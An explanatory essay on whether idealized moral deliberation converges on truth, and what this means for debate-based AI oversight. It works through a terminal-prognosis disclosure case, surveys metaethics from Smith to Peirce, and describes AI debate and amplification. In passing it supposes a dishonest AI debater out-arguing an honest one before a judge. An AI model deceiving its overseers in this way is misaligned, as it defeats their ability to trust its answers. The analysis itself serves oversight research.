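# Does idealized deliberation converge on moral truth, and what follows for debate-based oversight of AI?

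## What is the question, and why does AI oversight depend on it?

Idealized deliberation is reasoning and argument with full information, ample time, coherent beliefs, and freedom from bias and pressure. Many philosophers have held that people who deliberated like this for long enough would agree about moral questions, and that whatever they agreed on would be true. Since 2018, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have proposed supervising very capable AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. The proposal relies on a similar expectation, that the honest side will usually win. Whether this would work for moral questions depends partly on computer science and psychology, and partly on the much older question of whether good argument about morality leads people to agree on the truth.

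### The prognosis case

Suppose a doctor has a patient whose cancer has spread and who will probably die of it within months. The patient has not asked about the prognosis, and the patient's children want the doctor to keep quiet. The doctor asks an AI adviser whether it would be permissible to hide the prognosis. The hospital has two copies of the system debate the question rather than relying on a single answer. One copy argues for silence because the news would take away the patient's remaining hope, and because the family knows best how the patient would bear it. The other argues for telling the patient because nobody can decide well about treatment, money or farewells while believing something false about how long they have. They rebut each other for a few rounds. A member of the hospital's ethics committee then reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the doctor acts on the result.

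The hospital is fictional, but people do take such questions to AI. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, count chatbots among the most widely used tools for guidance on consequential decisions. Their advice moves users' moral judgments even when it comes without reasons, according to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025).

The moral disagreement is real too. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, put almost exactly this case to 800 people aged 65 and over in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Among European Americans, 69% thought the doctor should tell the patient that death was likely, compared with 63% of African Americans, 48% of Mexican Americans and 35% of Korean Americans. In every group at least 90% thought the doctor should tell the family, so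 the disagreement was largely about whether the patient should be told as well.

It is hard to know how much of that gap would remain if respondents were better informed. Some of it may come from different beliefs about facts that good studies could settle, such as how often bad news sends patients into despair. Respondents with more schooling were more likely to favor telling the patient, even after Blackhall and colleagues controlled for ethnicity. That fits this explanation, though schooling may also simply pass on the norms of American medicine. Studies seem much less likely to settle whether a terminal illness is the patient's own business or the family's.

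### Four claims

Someone who trusts the committee member's verdict as a guide to what is right could have any of four easily confused claims in mind.

1. Ideal deliberators would agree on whether the doctor may hide the prognosis (the convergence claim).
2. Whatever ideal deliberators agreed on would be true (the correctness claim).
3. In an argument between an honest and a dishonest party, the honest one wins (the honesty claim).
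4. Real judges, human or AI, come close enough to the ideal for any of this to help (the judge claim).

Convergence means that the parties end with the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Educated Europeans once agreed, wrongly, that the sun circles the earth. A question can also have a true answer that people never agree on. For example, the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died was either odd or even, but nobody will ever know which.

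In 1961, 90% of the doctors who answered a questionnaire preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (Novack, Plumer and colleagues, 1979) reports that when the medical staff of a university hospital were given the same questionnaire, 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell. Both groups gave clinical experience as the main ground for their policy. If the question had the same right answer in both years, one of these near-unanimous groups was wrong. The right answer may have changed because better treatment had made telling less harmful, but Novack and colleagues did not think the doctors were following evidence of that kind. They concluded that physicians still based their policies on "emotion-laden personal conviction". The earlier consensus was also limited to doctors. *The attitude towards disclosure of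 bad news to cancer patients* describes a 1962 survey of the American public in which 60% said that a person with cancer should be told.

These doctors may not have been tracking the truth. A process tracks the truth if its answer depends on what is true and would have differed had the truth differed. A stopped clock is right twice a day, but it doesn't track the time because its reading never changes. The definition sounds odd for morality, because many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different. A more usable test is to change the facts of the case and see whether the verdict changes when it should. Suppose the patient had said a year ago, "If it is ever hopeless, I don't want to know." Most people would think this affects what the doctor may do. If a committee would reach the same verdict with or without that fact, because its members simply follow hospital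 custom, its verdict doesn't track what matters, even when it happens to be right.

Each of the other claims can also hold while another fails. The correctness claim is about what would follow if ideal deliberators agreed, so it could hold even if they never did. If a thousand years of reflection would bring everyone to the truth about the prognosis, but a skilled liar could win every one-hour debate about it, the convergence and correctness claims would hold and the honesty claim would fail. Or honest debaters might reliably win disputes about survival statistics while ideal deliberators stayed divided over patients and families. As for the judge claim, a committee member could be patient, fair and well informed, reach the verdict that longer reflection would have confirmed, and still disagree with an equally good judge from another tradition. Two such judges could also agree because they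 share a mistake that no amount of reflection would remove.

The honesty claim assumes that the question under debate has a right answer, which is easy to miss in moral cases. When two debaters dispute what a survival study found, it is clear enough which of them is misreporting it. But in the prognosis debate, both copies might state only true facts and differ only in the conclusions they draw, so one of them can count as the honest side only if there is a right conclusion for it to defend.

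### Does deliberation discover moral truth or make it?

Moral deliberation might resemble a jury's verdict or a parliament's vote. A jury that convicts an innocent person has made a mistake, because the facts were there before the trial began, but a parliament that properly votes for a speed limit of 50 cannot be mistaken about what the limit is, because the vote sets the limit.

Moral realism here means the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it more broadly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, and notes that some accounts add independence from human thought. If moral truth is independent in this way, even ideal deliberators could get morality wrong, just as a jury can reach the wrong verdict.

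Constructivism, which is closer to the parliament, is the view that moral truth consists of what people would accept from some specified standpoint or procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports how the philosopher Christine Korsgaard contrasts her view with realism. Her realist opponents think some procedures for answering moral questions are correct because they track truths that exist independently of those procedures, while she thinks moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them.

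The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines moral relativism as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgments is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group of persons. On this view, "The doctor may hide the prognosis" could be true relative to one actual community and false relative to another. Relativism differs from moral skepticism, which holds that nobody is ever justified in accepting or rejecting a moral judgment, and from error theory, which holds that no moral claim is true. If error theory is right, ideal deliberators could agree on every moral claim they accept, and all of those claims would be false.

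How much defence each of the four claims needs depends on which of these views one holds. For a realist, the correctness claim could be false, so it needs some account of why better thinking would lead people towards facts that do not depend on thinking. Critics of realism argue that people would hold the same moral beliefs whatever the moral facts were. For a constructivist who has specified the right procedure, the correctness claim is true by definition, so the convergence claim needs the defence. If equally ideal deliberators would split over the prognosis, there may be no single truth about it. Some philosophers accept that risk. On Michael Smith's theory, for example, moral claims presuppose that fully rational people would agree. A constructivist can also design the procedure so that it always yields one answer, but must then defend the moral assumptions behind the design.

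Even if a procedure makes moral truth, as constructivists hold, an AI debate may still miss it. *Constructivism, Moral* explains that a constructivist who appeals to ideal conditions can say a group's basic agreement is mistaken, because actual agreements fall short of the ideal, whereas a simple relativist cannot. The committee member's verdict after a short exchange between two AI systems is an actual judgment made under far from ideal conditions. For realists and most constructivists, then, the debate is at best a fallible way to discover a moral truth that the verdict itself doesn't determine. A simple relativist would need to know which group's convictions the committee member was speaking for.

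### Scalable oversight, debate and amplification

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate outputs and pushing the system towards the outputs they rate highly. This stops working well once the raters cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a person trying to assess a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. An oversight method has to stay reliable even when the overseer could not reproduce the reasoning being assessed (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026), and it has to use far fewer resources than the system itself. The aim is often narrower than good judgment in general. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*,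 described it as getting reliable answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer, and accepted leaving many questions open as long as the answers given were right.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes AI debate, in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and developers would train the systems by having them play against each other many times, much as Go programs learn. The debates are mainly for training, and a system that has learned to give answers that survive attack can later answer without an opponent. The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is so, the best strategy is to tell the truth, because a capable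 opponent will expose anything else. The judge does not need to master the whole subject, since the debaters narrow their dispute to a small point that the judge can check. For example, if the system defending a doctor's silence cites a study as evidence that patients despair when they learn their prognosis, the other can direct the judge to the sentence reporting that they did not.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues to the judge for one answer, which may be right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of AI has this structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A doctor who asked an ordinary chatbot the prognosis question would be in the judge's position.

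*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of amplification in which a human expert splits a hard question into easier subquestions, copies of an AI system answer those, and the expert combines the results into an answer to the original question. Developers then train the system on the combined answers, and the expert repeats the process with stronger assistants. Applied to the prognosis, the subquestions might concern how reliable the doctor's estimate is, what the patient has said about wanting to know, and what patients in a similar position later wished their doctors had done. The human would still weigh the answers against each other. The standard for a good answer lies in how the person combines the parts, since the scheme has no external measure. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei note that combining them usually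 involves value judgments as well as facts.

### Where the four claims bear on oversight

Proposals of this kind take their target from idealized deliberation, sometimes explicitly. Shah and colleagues want oversight as good as that of a human who understood all the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest defining alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want, by the answers people would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and their biases pointed out. They distinguish this from what is good in some objective sense, which they think is not yet available as a training target, and so in effect they set the correctness claim aside.

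On factual questions, such as what a survival study found, few people doubt that fully informed people would agree and be right, so nearly all the uncertainty is about the honesty claim and the judge claim. Early experiments on debate tested those two claims, but Sandra Wachter, an Oxford researcher in ethics and law, remarked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the questions had clearly right or wrong answers, and that other matters are much grayer. Irving and colleagues had already written that one could believe in debate for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph and remain skeptical about complex moral questions. They wondered whether argument could move judges away from mistaken initial moral sentiments.

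On moral questions, even someone who has given up on objective truth and wants only what people would endorse on reflection still needs the convergence claim. If reflection leads different people to different conclusions, the verdict can depend on who the judge is. Based on the respondents' first answers, a judge picked at random from the European American respondents in Los Angeles would probably have sided with telling the patient, while one picked from the Korean American respondents probably would not have.

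Irving and Askell expect some disagreement between individuals and between cultures to persist after ideal reflection. They advise that an AI system should recognize such cases and either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or wait for humans to deliberate further. In the prognosis case, waiting favors one side, since a doctor who says nothing has done what that side recommends. Both sides might accept the approach that Blackhall and colleagues recommend to physicians, which is to ask patients whether they want to hear such news themselves or would prefer the family to handle it. But asking gives the patient a say, which some of these families would regard as exactly what they had asked the doctor to avoid.

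## Would fully informed and rational people agree about morality?

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we can expect fully rational people to agree about what to do in any situation, and that without such agreement there would be no moral facts. Many critics disputed this expectation, and thirty years later Smith conceded that his case for it had failed. He now defends a much smaller area of agreement.

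### Smith's argument

Smith wanted to reconcile three ideas that seem to conflict (Strandberg 2024, *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*). The first is that moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts. The second is that people who judge an act right feel some motivation to do it, unless something like weakness of will or depression interferes. The third is that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If "I ought to tell the patient" states a fact, as "the patient is 71" does, it is hard to see why believing it should go along with wanting to tell the patient.

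Smith's solution was that moral facts are facts about what people would want if they were fully rational. Applied to the prognosis case, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If it is right for the doctor to tell the patient, the doctor has a normative reason to do so, meaning a consideration that justifies the act.
2. What the doctor has a normative reason to do is whatever the doctor would want done in this situation if fully rational.
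3. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes finding the means to one's ends and imagining the options vividly, but mostly it consists of adjusting one's desires until they form a coherent and unified set.
4. Desires that a person just happens to have are arbitrary, and nothing arbitrary can justify an act. So normative reasons exist only if all fully rational people, wherever they started, would want the same thing done in the same circumstances.
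5. Telling the patient is morally right if all of them would want it and their desire has moral content, such as concern for people's flourishing or for equal respect.

Step 2 links moral belief to motivation. A doctor might believe that a fully rational version of themselves would want to tell, yet have no desire to. Smith counts this clash between belief and desire as incoherence, so he concludes that rational people will want to do what they believe is right.

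In step 4, "all fully rational people" covers every possible rational being. Smith (2024) explains why in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. Suppose everyone alive wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree, but only because they happened to have that desire. In a world where everyone wanted something else, the moral facts would be different, which is the relativism Smith hoped to avoid.

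Smith's reasons for optimism were mostly historical, and *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019) quotes three of them. People already agree about a great deal. Disputes that once looked as stubborn as today's, such as those over workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, ended partly through moral argument. Disputes that seem hopeless often have a cause, such as poor reasoning, that would not affect fully rational people. Smith thought the best explanation of all this was that argument leads people towards "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", meaning truths that people can know by thinking alone.

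### What would count as agreeing?

Fully rational people will presumably still like different flavors of ice cream, which seems to count against the claim that their desires would converge. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, says Smith answers this problem well by counting tastes as part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit the wine bar, and that the same would be true of the beer drinker if they preferred wine.

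That works less well for ideals than for tastes. Sobel takes the contrast from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, but he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. So on Sobel's reading, full convergence requires rational people to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes, and then to share all their ideals. This distinction matters when deciding whether to tell a dying patient the prognosis. Asking patients whether they want to hear bad news treats the matter as something like a taste. A family that thinks children should carry this burden for a dying parent may hold that as an ideal, which the parent's own preference would not override.

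It's also unclear whether converging means wanting the same outcome. Nathan Howard, writing in the same journal issue as Smith, imagines two parents who each have a child drowning, with only one life preserver between them. Each parent thinks "save my child", so in one sense they want the same thing, but they want different children saved and would fight over the life preserver.

### Can facts and coherence bring people together?

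Better information can remove some disagreement. Hubin (1999) points out in *Converging on values* that two people who disagree about welfare policy may come to agree once they know what each policy does. Facts can even change what people want for its own sake. Someone who learns that their dangerous hobby terrifies their family may lose the desire for it. But this happens only because the person already cares about the family, and Hubin sees no reason to think that facts would change the desires of someone who simply wants others to suffer.

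Smith relied on coherence to produce the rest of the agreement. Hubin accepts that it sometimes helps. For example, two people who care only about their friends might notice that they can name no relevant difference between friends and strangers, and so come to care about everyone. But he doubts that coherence always makes desires more justified. Suppose someone wants strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. Their desires would be more coherent if they wanted all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what mistake they are making now. Coherence can also make people disagree more. Hubin imagines two people who differ slightly about how progressive income tax should be. As they work out their views, one becomes a radical egalitarian and the other comes to believe in laissez-faire. He also thinks that some sets of desires could almost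 certainly be made coherent in two equally good ways, just as many theories can fit the same observations.

The prognosis case shows how this might happen. Suppose two members of the hospital's ethics committee, Ines and Tomas, accept all the same facts and think only two things matter here: the patient's control over the last months of life, and the patient's peace of mind. On a scale from 0 to 10, both give telling an 8 for control and a 3 for peace, and silence a 2 for control and an 8 for peace. They differ only in how they weight the two. Ines weights them equally, while Tomas puts 0.4 on control and 0.6 on peace.

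Ines and Tomas then reflect and adjust their weights to make their judgments consistent. Ines is sure that competent patients may refuse treatment even if they will die without it, so she raises her weight on control to 0.7. Tomas is sure that people should shield those they love from pointless distress, so he lowers his to 0.2.

| | Weight on control | Score for telling | Score for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
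| Ines before reflection | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Tomas before reflection | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Ines after reflection | 0.7 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Tomas after reflection | 0.2 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

Telling scores higher whenever the weight on control is above 5/11, or about 0.45. Ines and Tomas started close together on opposite sides of that threshold, and reflection moved each of them further from it. Neither has a false belief, and each applies their own weights consistently.

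The example assumes that no argument would show either set of weights to be wrong, which someone who expects convergence would deny. But that person then has to say what mistake Tomas, for instance, is making, without assuming that Ines is right. Smith now admits that he could not solve this problem. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises and finds satisfying grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon a contractualist, someone who derives moral requirements from principles that people could justify to one another. To say which is the ideal reasoner, one would need to know whose premises deserve belief. Smith could not appeal to the moral facts, because he was trying to establish them from what ideal reasoners agree on. In 1994 he blamed such failures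 to agree on groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now says that he never managed to define either without presupposing the answer.

Sobel thinks people would still have reasons even if rational people did not converge. On Smith's original view, without convergence nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain or to pick the ice cream they like, which Sobel finds absurd. He and Hubin both think that a person's reasons can depend on that person's own desires. On their view, Ines and Tomas could each have good reasons for their verdicts, so the hospital wouldn't get a single answer.

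### Daleks, criminals and Caligula

Ines and Tomas at least both care about the patient. Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, considers a harder case, the aliens of the television series *Doctor Who*. Daleks care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone who is not a Dalek, and they are brilliant logicians and planners. If being rational means little more than being consistent, Daleks are rational, and we have no reason to expect them to adopt human morality. We could define rationality to exclude Daleks, but Lenman thinks this would build so much morality into the definition that agreement among all rational beings would mean very little. He adds that anyone who believes rational argument would lead humans and Daleks to agree must accept that the Daleks might persuade the humans.

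*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* defends the philosopher Gilbert Harman's more human example of a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm people outside his organization. By stipulation, he has overlooked no evidence or argument and isn't weak-willed. Smith replied that such a criminal is intellectually arrogant, but that charge does not fit one who has listened carefully to everyone else's case and remains unmoved.

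Sharon Street accepts an even starker example in her 2009 article "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference": an ideally coherent Caligula, borrowed from Gibbard, who wants above all to make others suffer. For Street, a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, so this Caligula would have most reason to torture people. She makes this conclusion easier to accept by pointing out how strange he would have to be. Real tyrants have attachments and needs that conflict with their cruelty, so our reactions to them may be a poor guide to a creature with no such conflicts. *Subjectivism and moral authority* describes an artificial counterpart called Clippy, a system that would keep maximizing paperclips even after exhaustive reflection and with ideal understanding of all the non-moral facts.

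These cases seem to count directly against Smith's 1994 claim, since it was about all possible rational beings, but they don't show that humans would disagree. Lenman himself, following Gibbard, thinks what matters is what people can say to each other, and people share many needs and feelings that Daleks lack. Hubin warns that agreement reached this way might come from being human rather than from being rational. Such agreement would be enough for someone who wants to know only what people would endorse on reflection, but it would not give Smith the objectivity he wanted.

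### Has argument settled moral disputes before?

If the hope is for agreement among humans, history is the obvious evidence, but Sobel doubts that it supports Smith. He argues that the moral arguments that produced agreement often contained errors of fact and logic, and were often aimed at people who were badly placed to object or who already shared the speaker's moral vocabulary. Historical cases would support Smith only if good arguments had led radically different cultures to agree. Smith also shared Derek Parfit's hope that ethics would progress faster once it no longer depended on religion. Sobel replies that this further weakens the historical evidence, since so much past agreement depended on religion.

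Hassan lists other ways people can come to agree without good reasons. In an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room at first reported very different movements of a spot of light, but their reports converged once they had to describe the movements to a group. Hassan suggests that fear of standing out may make moral opinions converge too. Rulers have also rewarded conversion and taxed dissent. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give an example of pressure in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

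Michael Huemer, whose argument Hassan discusses, thinks such stories don't explain the larger pattern. Over the same few centuries, opinion in many countries turned against slavery and torture and in favor of democracy and votes for women. Huemer thinks it would be an odd coincidence if a separate accident had caused each of these changes, and that people were overcoming their biases and discovering moral facts. Hassan answers that a single non-rational cause could also produce a broad pattern. He illustrates this with Nietzsche's story, in which the value of equality spreads because it protects the weak, who are the majority.

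Hassan says the possibility of such explanations undermines the argument from history. That seems too strong, since a possible rival explanation weakens evidence without cancelling it. But he and Sobel are right that someone would have to show what caused the changes. We can't assume it was new evidence, which does not seem to have caused the American doctors' reversal on telling patients they had cancer.

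### A smaller agreement

Smith now tries to derive some shared desires from what it is to be an agent, that is, a being that acts on its beliefs and desires. Smith thinks we can rank agents by how well they do what agents do, just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts without approving of parasites. The best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances changed. This is hard for an agent if its later self or other agents might interfere. Smith argues that ideal agents would be much more secure if they wanted everyone to have the ability to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. So all ideal agents would share a desire to help and a desire not to interfere, but could otherwise want different things.

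A Dalek might ask why agents who depend on everyone's good behavior are better than agents who can overpower everyone else. Smith answers that domination is fragile, because a dominant agent could easily have met someone stronger. This answer may work against a rival theory on which ideal agents satisfy whatever coherent desires they have, but Smith postpones arguing that his own conception is the best available.

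Smith also admits that the two shared desires are vague and that people would need social rules to make them definite. For example, hiding the prognosis looks like interfering with the patient's ability to learn something important. But the patient hasn't asked, so saying nothing may only be a failure to help, and insisting on telling the patient might interfere with a wish to keep hoping. So Ines and Tomas could both accept all of Smith's new argument and still vote differently.

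In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit looked for agreement between moral theories instead of between desires. He revised three theories and argued that the revised versions support the same principles. Under his Kantian theory, people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. His version of contractualism, adapted from Scanlon, forbids acts ruled out by principles nobody could reasonably reject. Under rule consequentialism, people should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

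Parfit starts from the premise that everyone has strong impartial reasons to want things to go best. He argued that these reasons are strong enough that everyone could rationally choose the principles that would make things go best, even people who would lose out personally. Somebody would lack sufficient reason to choose any other principles. The Kantian test of what everyone could rationally choose therefore picks out the consequentialist principles, and Parfit argued that nobody could reasonably reject these either. He compared Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

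Susan Wolf objected, in a commentary published with the book, that a person might rationally prefer principles that protect people's autonomy even if other principles would have better results overall. If so, rational choice doesn't always lead to the consequentialist principles. Even people who accept Parfit's combined theory still have to decide what makes things go best, and Ines and Tomas disagree about that. Consequentialists who judge each act by its own results, as Shinger might, are not part of the agreement.

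### Who decides what counts as ideal?

There may be many ways to become fully informed and rational, though philosophers often write as if there were just one, and different ways may lead to different moral views. For example, the order in which someone hears arguments could matter. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, an online comment from 2013, raises the possibility that one person has several stable end points, depending on which arguments come first, or that the person's views never settle at all. Suppose Tomas spends a month with patients who felt betrayed when they discovered that their families had known, and then reads the best defenses of family decision-making. He might see those defenses as excuses, but if he had read them first, he might have seen the angry patients as exceptions.

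Someone also has to decide what the ideal conditions are. They must decide, for example, whether ideal deliberators should be calm or feel a patient's fear as vividly as possible, and whether a simple principle should give way when it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case, or the intuition should. A realist can say that the right conditions are those most likely to lead to the truth, although it's hard to identify them without already knowing some moral truths. A constructivist has no independent truth to aim at, so they need to justify the choice some other way.

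One option is to let people choose how they would like to be idealized. But a person's views about this may be confused or conflicting, and different people would choose different procedures. Someone who never wants to question a religious text would get an idealized self who never does. Letting the idealized self choose is circular, because we need a procedure to arrive at that self. Checking whether the person approves afterwards doesn't help much either, since a successfully brainwashed person would also approve. If someone else picks the procedure, such as a company or a government, their values may decide the result.

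Computer simulations suggest that reflection can narrow disagreement without ending it, though these are formal models and not studies of people. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, every simulated agent is sure to reach a coherent position of its own, but it is "surprisingly difficult" for a community to end up with only a few such positions. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) found that his model increased agreement but did not produce unique results.

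### How likely is agreement?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, even under reasonably good conditions, most people with power are unlikely to eventually converge on the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They are considering a world with very advanced AI, where people could reflect far more than anyone has so far.

How much people agree about morality today is probably weak evidence of whether they would agree if they were fully informed and rational. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ultimate values can all support them for now. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it could widen the differences between their views. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart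 after a hundred miles.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people's moral beliefs are more likely to converge if moral realism is true, but the truth might seem so strange that people would not want to act on it, or would avoid learning it. If realism is false, morality stays closer to what people already want, but there is less reason for different people to agree. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and obvious errors in reasoning, but people might choose advisers that share their starting assumptions, or ignore the advice.

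This is a much more demanding standard than a hospital needs. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that small moral differences can lead to very different ideas of the best possible future, so even a lot of agreement may not be enough. People with such differences could still agree that a doctor must not lie to a patient for money, and probably on many other practical questions. They seem less certain to agree about the prognosis, because that depends on how much weight to give control and peace of mind, which better facts and greater coherence may not settle.

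## If they agreed, would they be right?

Suppose Ines, Tomas and everyone else agreed, after ideal reflection, that the doctor should tell the patient. Some philosophers think this agreement would make the verdict true. Others think it would be evidence at most, and that the strength of the evidence would depend on why everyone agreed.

### Views on which agreement makes the verdict true

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that calling an act right means, roughly, that any ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine what each option would be like for everyone involved. The observer has no personal stake and no passions directed at particular people, but is consistent and otherwise psychologically normal. In the prognosis case, such an observer would imagine the patient's dread on hearing the news as vividly as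 the patient's confusion if nobody shared it. The proposal doesn't require an ideal observer to exist, because it is only about how one would react.

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, thought that people must test moral norms through discussion, since someone judging alone may misread other people's interests. Under his principle of universalization, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept how its general observance would be likely to affect each person's interests. The discussion must be open to anyone who can speak and act. All participants may make or question any claim and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use force or pressure to stop them.

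The doctor couldn't hold this discussion at the bedside, because a patient who joined a debate about whether to reveal the prognosis would learn it. But Habermas's principle applies to general norms, such as "doctors may hide a fatal prognosis if the family asks". Healthy people can discuss that norm, knowing they may one day be the patient or the patient's child.

Habermas defended the rules of discussion on the grounds that anyone who argues seriously already relies on them. Someone who argues that silencing opponents is a good way to convince people undermines their own argument. A common objection is that this may show only how people must behave while arguing. A father might let everyone speak at a family meeting and still see no reason to run the family by rules that everyone could accept.

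Constructivists disagree about whose standpoint matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantian constructivists think moral obligations are rooted in our nature as rational agents and so bind all rational beings. By contrast, on Sharon Street's 2008 definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. On this view, if everyone agreed about the prognosis after such scrutiny, the verdict would be true for each of them, but their agreement would add nothing, because each person's own values would already have settled the matter for that person.

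### Why trust the ideal judges?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can ask the same about ideal judges. If they approve of telling the patient because telling is right, it was right before they approved, and they are just good at recognizing what is right. If telling is right because they approve, it is unclear what they could base their approval on.

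Firth's defenders can say that ideal observers respond to ordinary facts, such as the decisions the patient still has to make, and that the observers' response gives those facts moral importance. But the observers then seem unnecessary, because we could say that the facts themselves make it right to tell the patient. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) reports a related objection from Nick Zangwill, that theories of this kind cannot accommodate the motive of duty. A doctor who tells the truth because it is right does not seem to be acting on a prediction about how an imaginary observer would react.

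One reason to appeal to ideal judges rather than actual ones is that if whatever a person approves of were right for that person, nobody could be mistaken about morality and, as *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out, reflection would be pointless. David Enoch, a realist, argued in the 2005 article "Why Idealize?" that views like Firth's need idealization but cannot justify it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out the argument. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to put a fresh battery in their watch, because there is a correct time that the watch might get wrong. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a dying battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, informing and calming a moral judge makes sense if the judge is trying to discover the moral truth. If the judge's reaction creates that truth, it is unclear why an informed, calm reaction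 should count for more than an ignorant, angry one.

A defender could say that idealized judges give more plausible answers. Enoch replied that many possible theories would give equally plausible answers, so a theory needs some other reason for choosing its idealizing conditions. A defender could also point out that people ordinarily try to imagine their options fully before deciding. Enoch thinks this doesn't help the defender, because people do it in the belief, right or wrong, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He conceded that his objection has less force against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value.

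Sobel answers that idealization gives people an accurate idea of their options. Someone testing which ice cream they like best might rinse their mouth between samples to taste each flavor properly. They can do this without believing that one flavor is best independently of anyone's tastes. Enoch published a further reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel was defending a theory of what is good for a person, and the answer covers only part of what Firth needs. It explains why an ideal observer should know the facts and imagine the options vividly, but not why the observer should be impartial. A daughter could know exactly what silence would be like for everyone and still care most about sparing her mother. We can discount her reaction only if we assume that morality requires impartiality, which is itself a moral claim, or at least a claim about what morality is.

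A constructivist like Street can avoid imposing conditions from outside. Suppose the doctor thinks, "I should keep quiet because the patient would want me to." This reason fails by the doctor's own standards if the patient would want to know. So the doctor has grounds to prefer a better-informed judgment, whether or not there are independent moral facts. This seems a good reply to Enoch, but it brings back the problem of the ideally coherent Caligula, whose own standards give him no reason to stop torturing people. A constructivist who wants to rule him out has to follow the Kantians and show that anyone who reasons is committed to morality.

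### When agreement is evidence

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, described truth in 1878 as the opinion that everyone who investigates will eventually agree on. He thought that something outside the investigators would lead them to agree, not that their agreement would make the opinion true. One of his examples was the speed of light. Astronomers can estimate it from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and physicists can measure it with mirrors on earth. As each group improves its methods, their results move closer together. Peirce denied that a state could find out the truth by producing agreement through force, teaching a single opinion to the young and frightening dissenters.

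Robust realists are moral realists who deny that moral truths reduce to natural facts, such as facts about what people want. For them, even agreement at the end of inquiry is only evidence, and it supports a moral claim only if the claim's truth is at least part of the best explanation of why people agree.

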